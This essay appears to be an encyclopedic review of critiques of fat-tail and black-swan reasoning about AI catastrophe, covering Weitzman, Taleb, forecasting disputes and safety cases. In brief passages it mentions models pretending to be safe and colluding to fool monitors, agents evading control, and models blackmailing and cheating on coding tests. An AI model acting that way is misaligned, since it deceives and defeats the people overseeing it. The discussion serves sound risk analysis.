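# Critiques of using fat tails and black swans to reason about catastrophic AI risk

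## What fat tails and black swans are, and why they are applied to AI

A quantity has a fat tail when the probability of extreme values falls so slowly as they get larger that a few of them can dominate the average or the total. A black swan is an event that lies outside an observer's expectations, has an extreme effect and seems explainable only afterwards. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, gave the term this meaning. Economists and risk analysts have long applied both ideas to market crashes, wars, pandemics and climate change. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used them to argue that a run of small, manageable failures is a poor guide to the worst that AI systems could do, and that developers and governments should act before the worst appears in the data.

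Critics reply that an AI catastrophe would be a one-off event with no underlying probability distribution, that claims about black swans can be impossible to test, and that the reasoning allows a tiny probability of an enormous loss to determine any decision. These objections apply more strongly to some versions of the argument than to others.

### Thin tails, fat tails and power laws

In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution or bell curve, extreme outcomes quickly become negligible. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, use body weight and wealth to illustrate the difference between thin and fat tails. No person weighs more than ten average adults, so no individual adds much to the total weight of a crowd. But one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined, so a single fortune can make up most of a group's total wealth.

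The economist Martin Weitzman drew the line more exactly. For Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, a tail is fat when its probability approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. By that test any quantity with a fixed maximum has a thin tail. The standard fat-tailed form is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is

P(X > x) = C · x^(−α)

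where C is a constant and α, the tail exponent, sets how fast the tail falls. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α, however large x already is: by 2 if α is 1, by 8 if α is 3. The smaller the exponent, the fatter the tail, and at 1 or below the distribution has no finite average at all. A normal curve behaves differently, because each further step outward cuts the chance by a larger factor than the step before.

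Weitzman (2011), in the lecture slides *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a normal curve with a power law (with α of about 2.97) for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He fitted both to a 50% chance of exceeding 3 degrees and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 degrees.

| Warming | Chance of exceeding it, normal curve | Chance of exceeding it, power law |
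|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 2% | 6% |
| 10 °C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12 °C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

We can't tell from the figures at 3 and 4.5 degrees which curve is right, but at 10 degrees the power law makes the outcome 20,000 times as likely as the normal curve does. Between 10 and 12 degrees, the power-law probability falls by less than half, while the normal probability falls by a factor of more than 2,000. Weitzman offered the comparison as a stress test for economic models, not as a forecast. On the same slide, he asked how anyone would know which form the tail takes.

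### Black swans and ruin

A fat tail is a property of a probability distribution, while whether an event is a black swan depends on whom it surprises. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gave black swans three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to their possibility, their impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make them look predictable. In a footnote, he rejected the idea that an event could be a black swan for every observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He advised becoming robust to black swans because he considered trying to predict them futile.

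Seven years later Taleb and four co-authors turned this advice into a rule for public policy. Their version of the precautionary principle applies to actions with a suspected risk of severe public harm. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action and forbids the action until science is nearly certain of its safety. They confine the rule to harm that is irreversible and systemic, meaning that it spreads instead of staying where it began. They also use this restriction to answer the complaint that precaution forbids everything.

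They mainly contrast localized harm with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Localized harm has independent causes and thin tails, and survivors can rebuild and learn from the record, so weighing costs against benefits makes sense. Ruin has interconnected causes and fat tails, and it leaves no one able to learn from it. They class small amounts of nuclear power as a localized risk because an accident stays regional and engineers have studied the dangers at length. They class genetically modified crops as a risk of ruin because the plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones irreversibly.

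They give two reasons for treating ruin separately. First, small risks accumulate. Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin today has no reason to refuse the same chance tomorrow. After 10,000 such exposures the probability of ruin is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and after 50,000 it is above 99%. Second, they count a permanent loss as infinite, so no finite benefit can offset it. The first argument is stronger because it doesn't rely on infinities, though it does require the risk to recur.

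### The dismal theorem

Taleb and his co-authors trace fat tails to interdependence, where a shock in one place sets off others. In his 2009 paper, Weitzman described how ignorance can also produce a fat tail, even when the underlying process has a thin one. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose that some outcome y follows a normal curve. In his model y is the growth of consumption on a logarithmic scale, after subtracting all damage from climate change, so a catastrophe is a very negative y. If analysts knew the spread of the curve, they could ignore the extremes. They have to estimate the spread, however, from n observations together with prior knowledge, whose strength he labels k. The estimate always leaves some probability on spreads much wider than the best guess. To find the chance of an extreme outcome, the analyst averages over all the possible spreads, and far out in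 the tail the widest ones contribute nearly everything. The averaged curve looks like a bell in the middle, but its extremes follow a power law:

f(y) ∝ |y|^(−(n + k)) for large |y|

Here f is the probability density. The chance of exceeding a given size falls one power more slowly, so the tail exponent α as defined above is n + k − 1. More observations or firmer prior knowledge make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of either makes it normal. The result also holds for many other starting distributions, including some in which the size of a catastrophe is bounded once the scale is known.

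As y falls, the probability shrinks as a power, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to a risk-averse society grows exponentially. The exponential growth outpaces the fall in probability, so if the loss has no bound, the expected loss grows without limit, whatever the values of n and k. Strictly, the amount of present consumption that society would give up for one guaranteed unit in the future is what grows without limit.

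Weitzman knew that an infinite price is absurd, so he made it finite by putting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to the value that a society places on its own survival, and the price depends heavily on that value. He calculated that if survival is worth 1,000 times consumption per head, a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe justifies giving up about 83% of consumption to avoid it. If survival is worth 100 times consumption per head, roughly his figure for one person's life, the same formula gives about 33%. No data can determine this value. The economist William Nordhaus, for one, argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

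Weitzman was writing about climate change, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among other catastrophes the theorem might cover, along with pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology and nuclear proliferation. He judged none of them nearly as pressing as climate change, and admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He gave reasons for only two of these judgments, and neither concerned computers. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so n is large. Natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, so k is large for modified crops. A technology with a short record and no natural precedent would seem to have a low n + k, which by his own test puts it nearer to climate change than to asteroids. This assumes that AI has a reference class from which the n observations could come.

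Genetically modified crops also show how much the mathematics of fat tails leaves to judgment. Weitzman thought they were extremely unlikely to cause an ecological disaster, while Taleb and his co-authors used them as their main example of a technology that needs severe limits. Both sides were reasoning about tails, but they disagreed about how far evolution had already tested such modifications.

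### How writers on AI use the two ideas

The legal scholar Noam Kolt brought Taleb's term "black swan" into AI law with *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023). He argued that AI would cause unexpected harms because larger models had already gained abilities that their developers did not foresee, and because tests reveal only the abilities that someone thinks to test. His examples included farming systems that cause widespread crop failure and drug-discovery tools used to design chemical weapons. He expected such harms to arise from how software interacts with the institutions around it, which makes them hard to find by inspecting a single product.

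From this Kolt inferred that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to worst cases, and that regulators should run a varied portfolio of rules and keep testing them. He rejected the precautionary principle because, in his view, it neglects both what society loses by forgoing a technology and the harm that regulation can do, for instance by slowing work on safety tools. He preferred maximin, a rule he took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for situations where nobody can assign probabilities. Under maximin, regulators choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This is closer to Taleb's position than it looks, because if extinction is a possible outcome of only one of two policies, regulators following maximin would also choose the safer one, whatever the odds.

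*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies the idea of fat tails to research standards. It starts from the premise that alignment research, which tries to keep capable AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values, faces a fat-tailed risk. It concludes that average performance is the wrong thing to measure. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. The paper compares alignment with aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

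Navaie does not propose that number for AI, and concedes that alignment lacks the base rates, defined failure modes and stable dynamics needed to make it meaningful. Navaie assumes the fat tail rather than measuring it, and argues from it that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when the failure it rules out is worse and less reversible. Independent teams should also try to break the claim, on this account. Current practice appears to fall short. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent check of its central claim, though the sample is tiny and one person did all the coding.

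These recommendations differ, but they share the argument that missing data is a reason for caution. When the tail is fat, most of the harm comes from rare events that a short record will usually miss, so a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Taleb and colleagues give the example of financial data from the decades before 2008, which looked calm and misled those who relied on them. When the possible harm is ruin, direct evidence would come too late. Poor models don't justify optimism either, because someone who dismisses forecasts of catastrophe on those grounds has no better models to support the reassurance, and wider uncertainty about the scale of harm makes the tail fatter. Weitzman argued that the fuzzier the tail probabilities are, "the less ignorable" they become.

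The argument applies only if the possible loss has no known upper limit, and it supports more caution but doesn't establish how much. When asked how much more his theorem warranted, Weitzman said he did not know.

### Three separate claims

Writers who use these ideas often don't distinguish between three claims: that AI harms are fat-tailed, that the worst event will be unforeseen, and that precautions are therefore needed.

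The claim that harms are fat-tailed is about the distribution of losses, so loss data can count for or against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, makes this claim while relying little on the others. Incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses grow. In 2022, the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, it was a lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search, which cost a Minnesota solar company contracts worth tens of millions. The paper concludes only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling them. That caution is right, because growing use would produce larger record losses even if the tail were thin.

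The claim that the worst event will be unforeseen is about what people know. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot even list the catastrophes to which they would need to assign probabilities. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios and that insurers then estimate their likelihood and cost, much as American insurers already do for imagined terrorist attacks. They aim to temper both overreaction and complacency. Surprise and fat tails can also occur separately. Pandemics have fat tails and epidemiologists expect more of them, while a wholly unexpected accident can come from a process whose losses are limited.

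The claim that precaution is due is a judgement about what to do, and it needs its own premises about whether the harm would amount to ruin and what would be lost by abstaining. It does not require a fat tail. Taleb and his co-authors apply their principle to global harm whether its probability is known or unknown. The principle would therefore cover a foreseen event with a known one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and otherwise no harm, although such an event has no fat tail. Kolt expects surprises but rejects the principle. Showing that nobody can estimate a tail for AI losses therefore does not by itself answer the argument from ruin.

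## The objection that a one-off catastrophe has no distribution to estimate

To estimate a tail, an analyst needs past cases, such as an insurer's records of car crashes, and there are none of AI systems causing human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based an objection on this gap in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar cases, by deduction from a theory, or by pointing to a record of good forecasts, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

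### Reference classes and asteroids

Induction needs a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing one always takes judgement. A car insurer's estimate might shift by 20% depending on the data set, but it would still be good enough to use. Political upheavals are harder, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even apparent black swans, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, belong to usable reference classes. To Narayanan and Kapoor, extinction caused by AI seems far more unusual than these upheavals. Others have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

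They contrast AI with asteroid impacts. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They can use these to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, then extend that relationship to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics can then be used to estimate the energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough for world agriculture to collapse. So an unprecedented event can have a well-founded probability if small and large cases come from the same process and a known mechanism links size to harm. For AI, some researchers have tried to deduce from the workings of the brain how much computing power human-level systems need, but even a correct figure would provide no information about loss of control.

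In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from reference classes, collecting as many as seemed relevant to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). The estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Weighted average over 50 years |
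|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that could have seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |

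Choices within a row affect the estimate as much as the choice of row. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. That gives an estimate of 50% if humans are the only relevant case, about 6% if they are counted as one of the eight living species of great ape, and 0.1% if they are counted as one of about 450 primate species. For inventions, the formula is 1/(2 + 2n), where n is the number of threatening inventions that humanity has survived. It gives about 5% if inventions are counted by broad category and 0.6% if they are counted singly. Because no invention has caused extinction, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption.

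Freitas-Groff offers these figures as a starting point, and they show which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low number. But the highest figure is more than 1,000 times the lowest, and only judgement can narrow that range, which was the original objection.

### Testing the forecasters

A forecaster with a good record might deserve trust without explaining each number. The most elaborate attempt to rely on such forecasters was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. Participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. These four-year-old numbers are better evidence of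 how much informed people disagreed than of the risk today.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records could not settle such a disagreement. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always reports the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, a floor of ε worsens G's score by an average of about ε² per question. Luck affects the scores far more, with a variance of about 0.1. A 95% chance that F scores better therefore requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million when ε is 1%. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it requires about a trillion.

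These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from which questions each one got. If they answer the same questions, much of that noise cancels, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. Only around 1,000 of those forecasts concern events rarer than 1%, and the rest don't help tell G apart from F. A tournament with only rare events could therefore do it with roughly 1,000 questions, which is difficult but possible. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

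They also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. It also rewards an uncertain forecaster for reporting the mean of a range of probabilities, and a few high values can pull that mean well above the median. But calculating the expected loss requires the mean, so this is a weak reason to adjust the forecasts downward.

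Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not justify burdensome measures, such as restricting AI development, with numbers that nobody can defend. They don't think it is meaningless to give a unique event a probability. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their essay's claim that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, but that is a principle about government and gives no reason to think the risk is small. Defenders of forecasting add that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. Someone who states a number can also say how far a particular event, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, would change it.

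In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They favour a broad set of defences in which resilience is central and alignment is only one part. This fits the 2024 advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, and it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction. But resilience only works if someone survives to recover, so it helps much more with large losses than with ruin.

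### Whether extinction has a tail

Extinction is a yes-or-no event with only one size, so it may have a probability but has no tail. The sizes of AI harms, measured in money or deaths, can have a distribution even if nobody can estimate the chance of extinction. But a good estimate of that distribution would give the chance of extinction only if extinction followed the same distribution as smaller accidents.

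Deaths also have a maximum, the world's population. That makes the tail thin by Weitzman's definition, yet deaths could follow a power law across many orders of magnitude before the limit matters. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this problem for pandemics in 2020. They stretched the scale so that the maximum moves to infinity:

z = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Here y is the number of deaths, L is the smallest event that counts and H is the world's population. If H is 8 billion and L is small, 80 million deaths stay at about 80 million on the new scale, while 4 billion become 5.5 billion and 7.9 billion become 35 billion. An analyst can fit a power law to the rescaled numbers and convert the results back, which gives a finite average even where a power law without a limit would have none.

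Killing everyone corresponds to an infinite z, and any fitted curve gives that a probability of zero, so the method rules out extinction whatever the data are. It can estimate the chance that an event kills 99% of humanity, but anyone who thinks AI could kill the last survivors has to add a separate probability for that, which can't be estimated by fitting a curve.

### How far a short record reaches

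Even for the sizes of harm, a short record provides little information about extremes. In an invented example, an insurer estimates a tail exponent of 1.0 from 25 AI incidents that each cost more than $1 million. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of incidents, or 0.2, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. For an exponent α, the chance that the next such incident will cost more than $10 billion, which is 10,000 times the $1 million threshold, is 10^(−4α).

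| Tail exponent | Chance that an incident exceeds $10 billion | Average wait at 25 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 250 | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 400 years |
| 1.4 | 1 in 400,000 | 16,000 years |

With 2,500 incidents and the same estimate, the range would shrink to between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 14,000, which is why thousands of small impacts are useful to astronomers.

Weitzman's point that ignorance fattens the tail applies here too. If the insurer averages over the plausible exponents, treating the error as normally distributed, the chance is about 1 in 1,800. That is more than five times the chance using the best estimate alone, because low exponents raise the average much more than high ones reduce it. A short record is therefore a poor reason to settle on a low probability. But the average assumes that the power law continues far beyond the largest loss on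 record, and the insurer cannot test that with 25 incidents.

The example also assumes a stable distribution, even though new models gain abilities, developers add safeguards after failures, and customers give AI systems new kinds of work. Suppose a new generation of models lowers the exponent from 1.0 to 0.8. The chance of a $10 billion loss rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,600, but 25 more incidents would be too few to reveal the change. Better safeguards could raise the exponent, which would be just as hard to detect. By the time the insurer had enough data, developers might have replaced the models again.

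The incidents with AI agents that developers disclosed in 2026 could serve as the small impacts only if they had a common measure of size, like the energy of an impact, and someone estimated how many incidents went undetected or undisclosed. They would also have to come from the same process as a catastrophe. An agent that exceeds its permissions by mistake and one that deliberately evades control might leave similar records, but different things would make each of them worse. Without any extrapolation to extinction, disclosures can still show which safeguards fail and, if incidents are counted consistently, could show whether failures are becoming more common.

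Freitas-Groff tried the extrapolation with an earlier public database of AI incidents. The database contained at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and fewer than ten on most reasonable counts. The estimated chance that a critical incident would kill 8 billion people ranged from zero to 1.3 in 100,000, depending on the curve and on which harms counted. None of the curves passed a test of fit. In one comparison, the estimated risk in a single year was greater than the risk from all AI companies since 1982. Freitas-Groff called that a fluke of the fitting and judged this reference class uninformative about extinction.

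Theory might replace the missing data. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models a system that stays safe until some variable c, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, passes a threshold c₀, then jumps to a harmful state. Suppose the damage is unlimited at the threshold and shrinks beyond it as (c − c₀)^(−k). Damage then exceeds y only if c lands within about y^(−1/k) above the threshold, and the probability of that is proportional to y^(−1/k). Damage therefore follows a power law with exponent 1/k, even if c is normally distributed. If damage instead grows with distance past the threshold, as in the paper's main example, it follows a power law only if c itself does.

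The fat tail thus comes from an assumption about damage that Perrier does not test on any AI system. The practical advice, to find such variables and keep them away from their thresholds, doesn't depend on that assumption. If AI does have such thresholds, the model is also a reason not to extrapolate from small incidents, because losses below the threshold are zero or limited and can't be used to estimate the size of losses beyond it.

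### Whether rival views predict the same evidence

Some critics think the evidence on AI risk is not only scarce but may also fail to favour one world view over another. In Bayesian reasoning, new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose one world view holds that advanced AI leads to disaster by default, and another that institutions will keep it in check. If both fit everything that has happened so far equally well, the ratio is 1, and each side's probability still reflects only the view it started with. Asteroid risk doesn't have this problem because everyone accepts the same mechanics. A civilisation that had never seen an impact could still calculate the danger from a moon-sized rock it saw through its telescopes.

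The argument is valid, but the two views probably don't predict the same evidence. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about how training works, how companies compete and how fast institutions respond, and observations can inform all three questions. If training tends to give models hidden goals, tests should find more covert sabotage as models become more capable, whereas they should find less if ordinary product development corrects such faults. Even if each observation is only 1.1 times as likely under one view as under the other, 50 independent observations multiply the odds in favor of the first view by more than 100.

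Critics can answer that people adjust their views to fit whatever happens, and that the same news can push two camps in opposite directions. When a model finds many flaws in software, one camp may see a new weapon and the other a better defence. This describes fairly how people argue, and the 2022 tournament is consistent with it. But critics who give this answer concede that evidence bears on the question and that the camps disagree only about how. As a remedy, critics propose that rivals agree before a test what each result would mean, which could work only if some evidence before a catastrophe can distinguish the views.

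Another version of the objection is that some writers define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and nobody can confirm from a finite stretch of history that a loss is permanent. This is a good reason to forecast something more definite, such as extinction or a given number of deaths by a given date.

### Very low probabilities in large systems

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, defends giving a catastrophe a very low probability, whereas some other critics say that nobody can know the probability. The essay rejects assigning at least 1% or 5% to an unprecedented disaster merely because smaller ones have occurred. It argues that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one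 in a trillion. The essay also cites networks with random links, where the chance that some route visits every point once jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the number of links grows.

The coin example assumes independence. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single manufacturer made all 40 coins with two heads. The chance of 40 heads is then about 1 in 1,000, roughly a billion times higher than with fair coins. Copies of one AI model similarly share its flaws, so multiplying their separate chances of failure could greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail. The network example shows only that probabilities can be extreme. Knowing which extreme applies requires knowing which side of the threshold the system is on.

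From the New World also appeals to history, using earlier scientific and industrial revolutions as a reference class because they slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence. A reader of the essay countered with a different reference class, the disappearance of the other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived. Another reader reached a low but real probability by adding up scenarios, including a system trained towards the wrong goal and a person who deliberately builds a destructive one. The coin-flip argument works against this estimate only if each scenario needs many independent things to go wrong. The essay is right that complexity alone doesn't justify a floor of 1%, but some floor may be justified because the reasoning behind a tiny number could be mistaken.

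### Building estimates from scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. They want insurance underwriters to assess scenarios that would stand in for the missing cases. Multiplying each scenario's estimated frequency by its estimated cost and adding the results gives a running estimate of the risk, which always leaves out whatever nobody has imagined. In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the subway shuts down. Because the underwriters don't write the scenarios themselves, they can give a vivid story a very low frequency.

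The insurance precedent is weakest for estimating how often catastrophes happen, which is the estimate most needed for AI. The American terrorism-insurance exercise gives insurers the place, time and size of an imaginary bomb, and they mainly estimate the losses, not the frequency of such attacks. For AI catastrophes, underwriters have no more cases to learn from than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nothing checks these estimates until a catastrophe occurs. Their model assumes that the errors in estimated losses average zero.

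The model also needs losses with a finite mean and variance. A power law with an exponent of 1.0, as in the invented example, has neither unless losses have a maximum, and even then the few largest scenarios could dominate the total. A misaligned AI system might also choose an attack that it knew nobody had described, so the authors suggest keeping some scenarios secret. Scenarios are most useful for finding places to intervene, which doesn't require probabilities. In the subway case, a developer could watch for requests to design cheap poisons, and security agencies could check the laboratories that stock the ingredients.

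## The objections from untestable claims and Pascal's mugging

Unlike a scenario, the bare warning that a black swan may come doesn't describe what might happen, and it is compatible with any record of safe operation. If AI systems run for ten years without a disaster, whoever gave the warning can reply that the disaster still lies ahead. Taleb and colleagues argue that one catastrophe refutes a claim of safety, while surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. This asymmetry is a good reason to distrust short safety records, but it doesn't make the warning testable.

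A warning becomes testable once it includes a failure rate. Suppose a system handles 100,000 test inputs without a serious failure. If the true rate were above 3 in 100,000, testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one, so they can reject rates that high with some confidence. But a system that fails once in a million inputs would pass the same test about 90% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence against failures that rare.

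The term "black swan" is also a problem because whether an event is one depends on whom it surprises. Researchers have warned for years that AI systems might escape human control. If that happens, it will be a black swan only for people who never took the warnings seriously. If the black swan is instead a disaster that nobody has imagined, that possibility can justify general precautions, such as being able to shut systems down, but it is not evidence for any particular catastrophe.

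### Three definitions in AI research

AI researchers have tried to define "black swan" more precisely. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a guide to how developers could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, uses the term for a rare but catastrophic failure. Evaluators may miss such a failure because users give a system far more inputs than evaluators can test. Car makers have the same problem, since many more cars are driven than stress-tested.

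Developers can test for such failures by counting smaller violations. They can expand deployment in stages, watch whether the violation rate rises, and arrange safeguards so that several must fail together before anyone is harmed. If an AI agent and two monitoring models each fail independently once in 1,000 cases, all three fail together once in a billion. But a single trick that fools all three could make joint failures a million times more common. Clymer and colleagues warn that models that only pretend to be safe could act together without any earlier sign. Developers have to address failures like these by listing the possible common causes and arguing that each is unlikely, and the list may be incomplete.

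Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that black swans can occur even in an unchanging world, because people misjudge it. They define a black swan as an event that has a small but real probability, which people treat as zero, and that causes a far worse loss than people believe. One of their examples is the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in its last 72 hours.

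Researchers could test this in a simulation by comparing what players believe with the true odds. The players might well err in the other direction. In the paper's insurance example, most people pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true odds of an AI catastrophe or can check in advance whether a particular belief fits the definition.

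Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety should be antifragile, Taleb's word for things that improve under stress. They say a black swan occurs when the course of action that looks best in someone's mistaken model does much worse in reality than the best one available, and they describe such events as "inevitable" in complex systems. But their theorem shows only that someone could construct a mistaken model that leads to disaster in any setting with at least three states and two steps, not that anyone would use it.

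They add that people disagree so deeply about AI risk that at least one camp must be wrong. But the pessimists could be the ones who are wrong, in which case the definition would count the benefits lost through too much caution as a black swan.

The claim that black swans are inevitable gives no date, so no record of safe operation could refute it. Jin and Lee's practical proposal, to track whether the gap shrinks over time, is easier to test. Researchers can measure the gap directly in a simulation. For a deployed system, they could bring in new testers each round, keep the effort the same, and count the serious new failures found. A falling count would be evidence of improvement, but only against the kinds of attack that testers think of.

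### The charge that predictions of doom are unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training methods like today's would give superhuman AI alien goals and that it would then kill everyone. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a commercial stake in the answer. Their essay doesn't mention black swans. Yudkowsky and Soares predict one particular catastrophe with great confidence, which is nearly the opposite of warning about a surprise.

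Barnett and colleagues ask that the theory predict something about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They agree that asking for evidence from the superintelligence itself would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour in current models is weak evidence about their goals, because companies trained them to seem friendly. The critics answer that one could use the same reasoning to suspect that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

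Yudkowsky and Soares do cite the behaviour of existing models, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is human rather than alien, and so supports the opposite theory. They also say that if the theory were right, people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. But evidence can contradict the theory only if the theory makes predictions. The critics' remaining complaint is that the theory's defenders reinterpret it after each new result.

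Whether a prediction is testable also depends on the rival view it is tested against. Many people who worried early about AI expected general systems that pursue goals across many tasks. Events could count for or against their view when the rival view was that AI would remain a set of narrow tools. Events provide much less evidence when the rival view also expects powerful general agents but holds that developers will keep them safe. To the extent that these two views predict the same events before the decisive moment, the forecast of safety is as untestable as the forecast of doom.

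Barnett and colleagues' forecast has this problem. They expect developers to keep finding and fixing faults, as OpenAI did between its language models GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can test ideas on weak systems, but say those ideas must work at the first attempt on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Success with weak systems cannot settle whether they will. Barnett and colleagues also expect a long middle stage in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but cannot take over the world, much like Microsoft today. If that stage comes, developers will be able to see whether their fixes hold.

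The two sides don't always owe the same amount of evidence, though. Someone who is nearly certain of either doom or safety claims to know a great deal about how AI systems work, and that knowledge should produce unusual predictions that come true along the way. Someone who gives doom a 5% chance claims to know much less.

### Pascal's mugging

If no evidence can refute a claim, no evidence can reduce its probability to zero. When the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny remaining probability can dominate an expected-value calculation. Yudkowsky himself named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can name an enormous number with a few symbols, so the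 number of victims can grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks. Multiplying the probability by the loss then favours paying. Yudkowsky thought paying was plainly wrong, and asked what rule would stop a reasoning machine from doing it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the bargain look good. All the amounts are finite, but the trick works because there is no limit to how much Pascal can value a reward.

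Critics say that concern about AI extinction works in the same way, with the whole human future in place of the mugger's reward.

### How an unlimited loss produces the problem

Standard economic formulas can lead to the same result. Weitzman's dismal theorem relies on a utility function in which the harm from lost consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010) criticised this function in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Suppose that an asteroid might wipe out all consumption and that $10 trillion would deflect it. A society with this utility function would spend the money even if the probability of impact were 10^(−20). If it instead compared the $10 trillion with the expected loss in dollars, it would spend the money only if the impact cost at least 10^33 dollars, about 10 billion billion years of world output.

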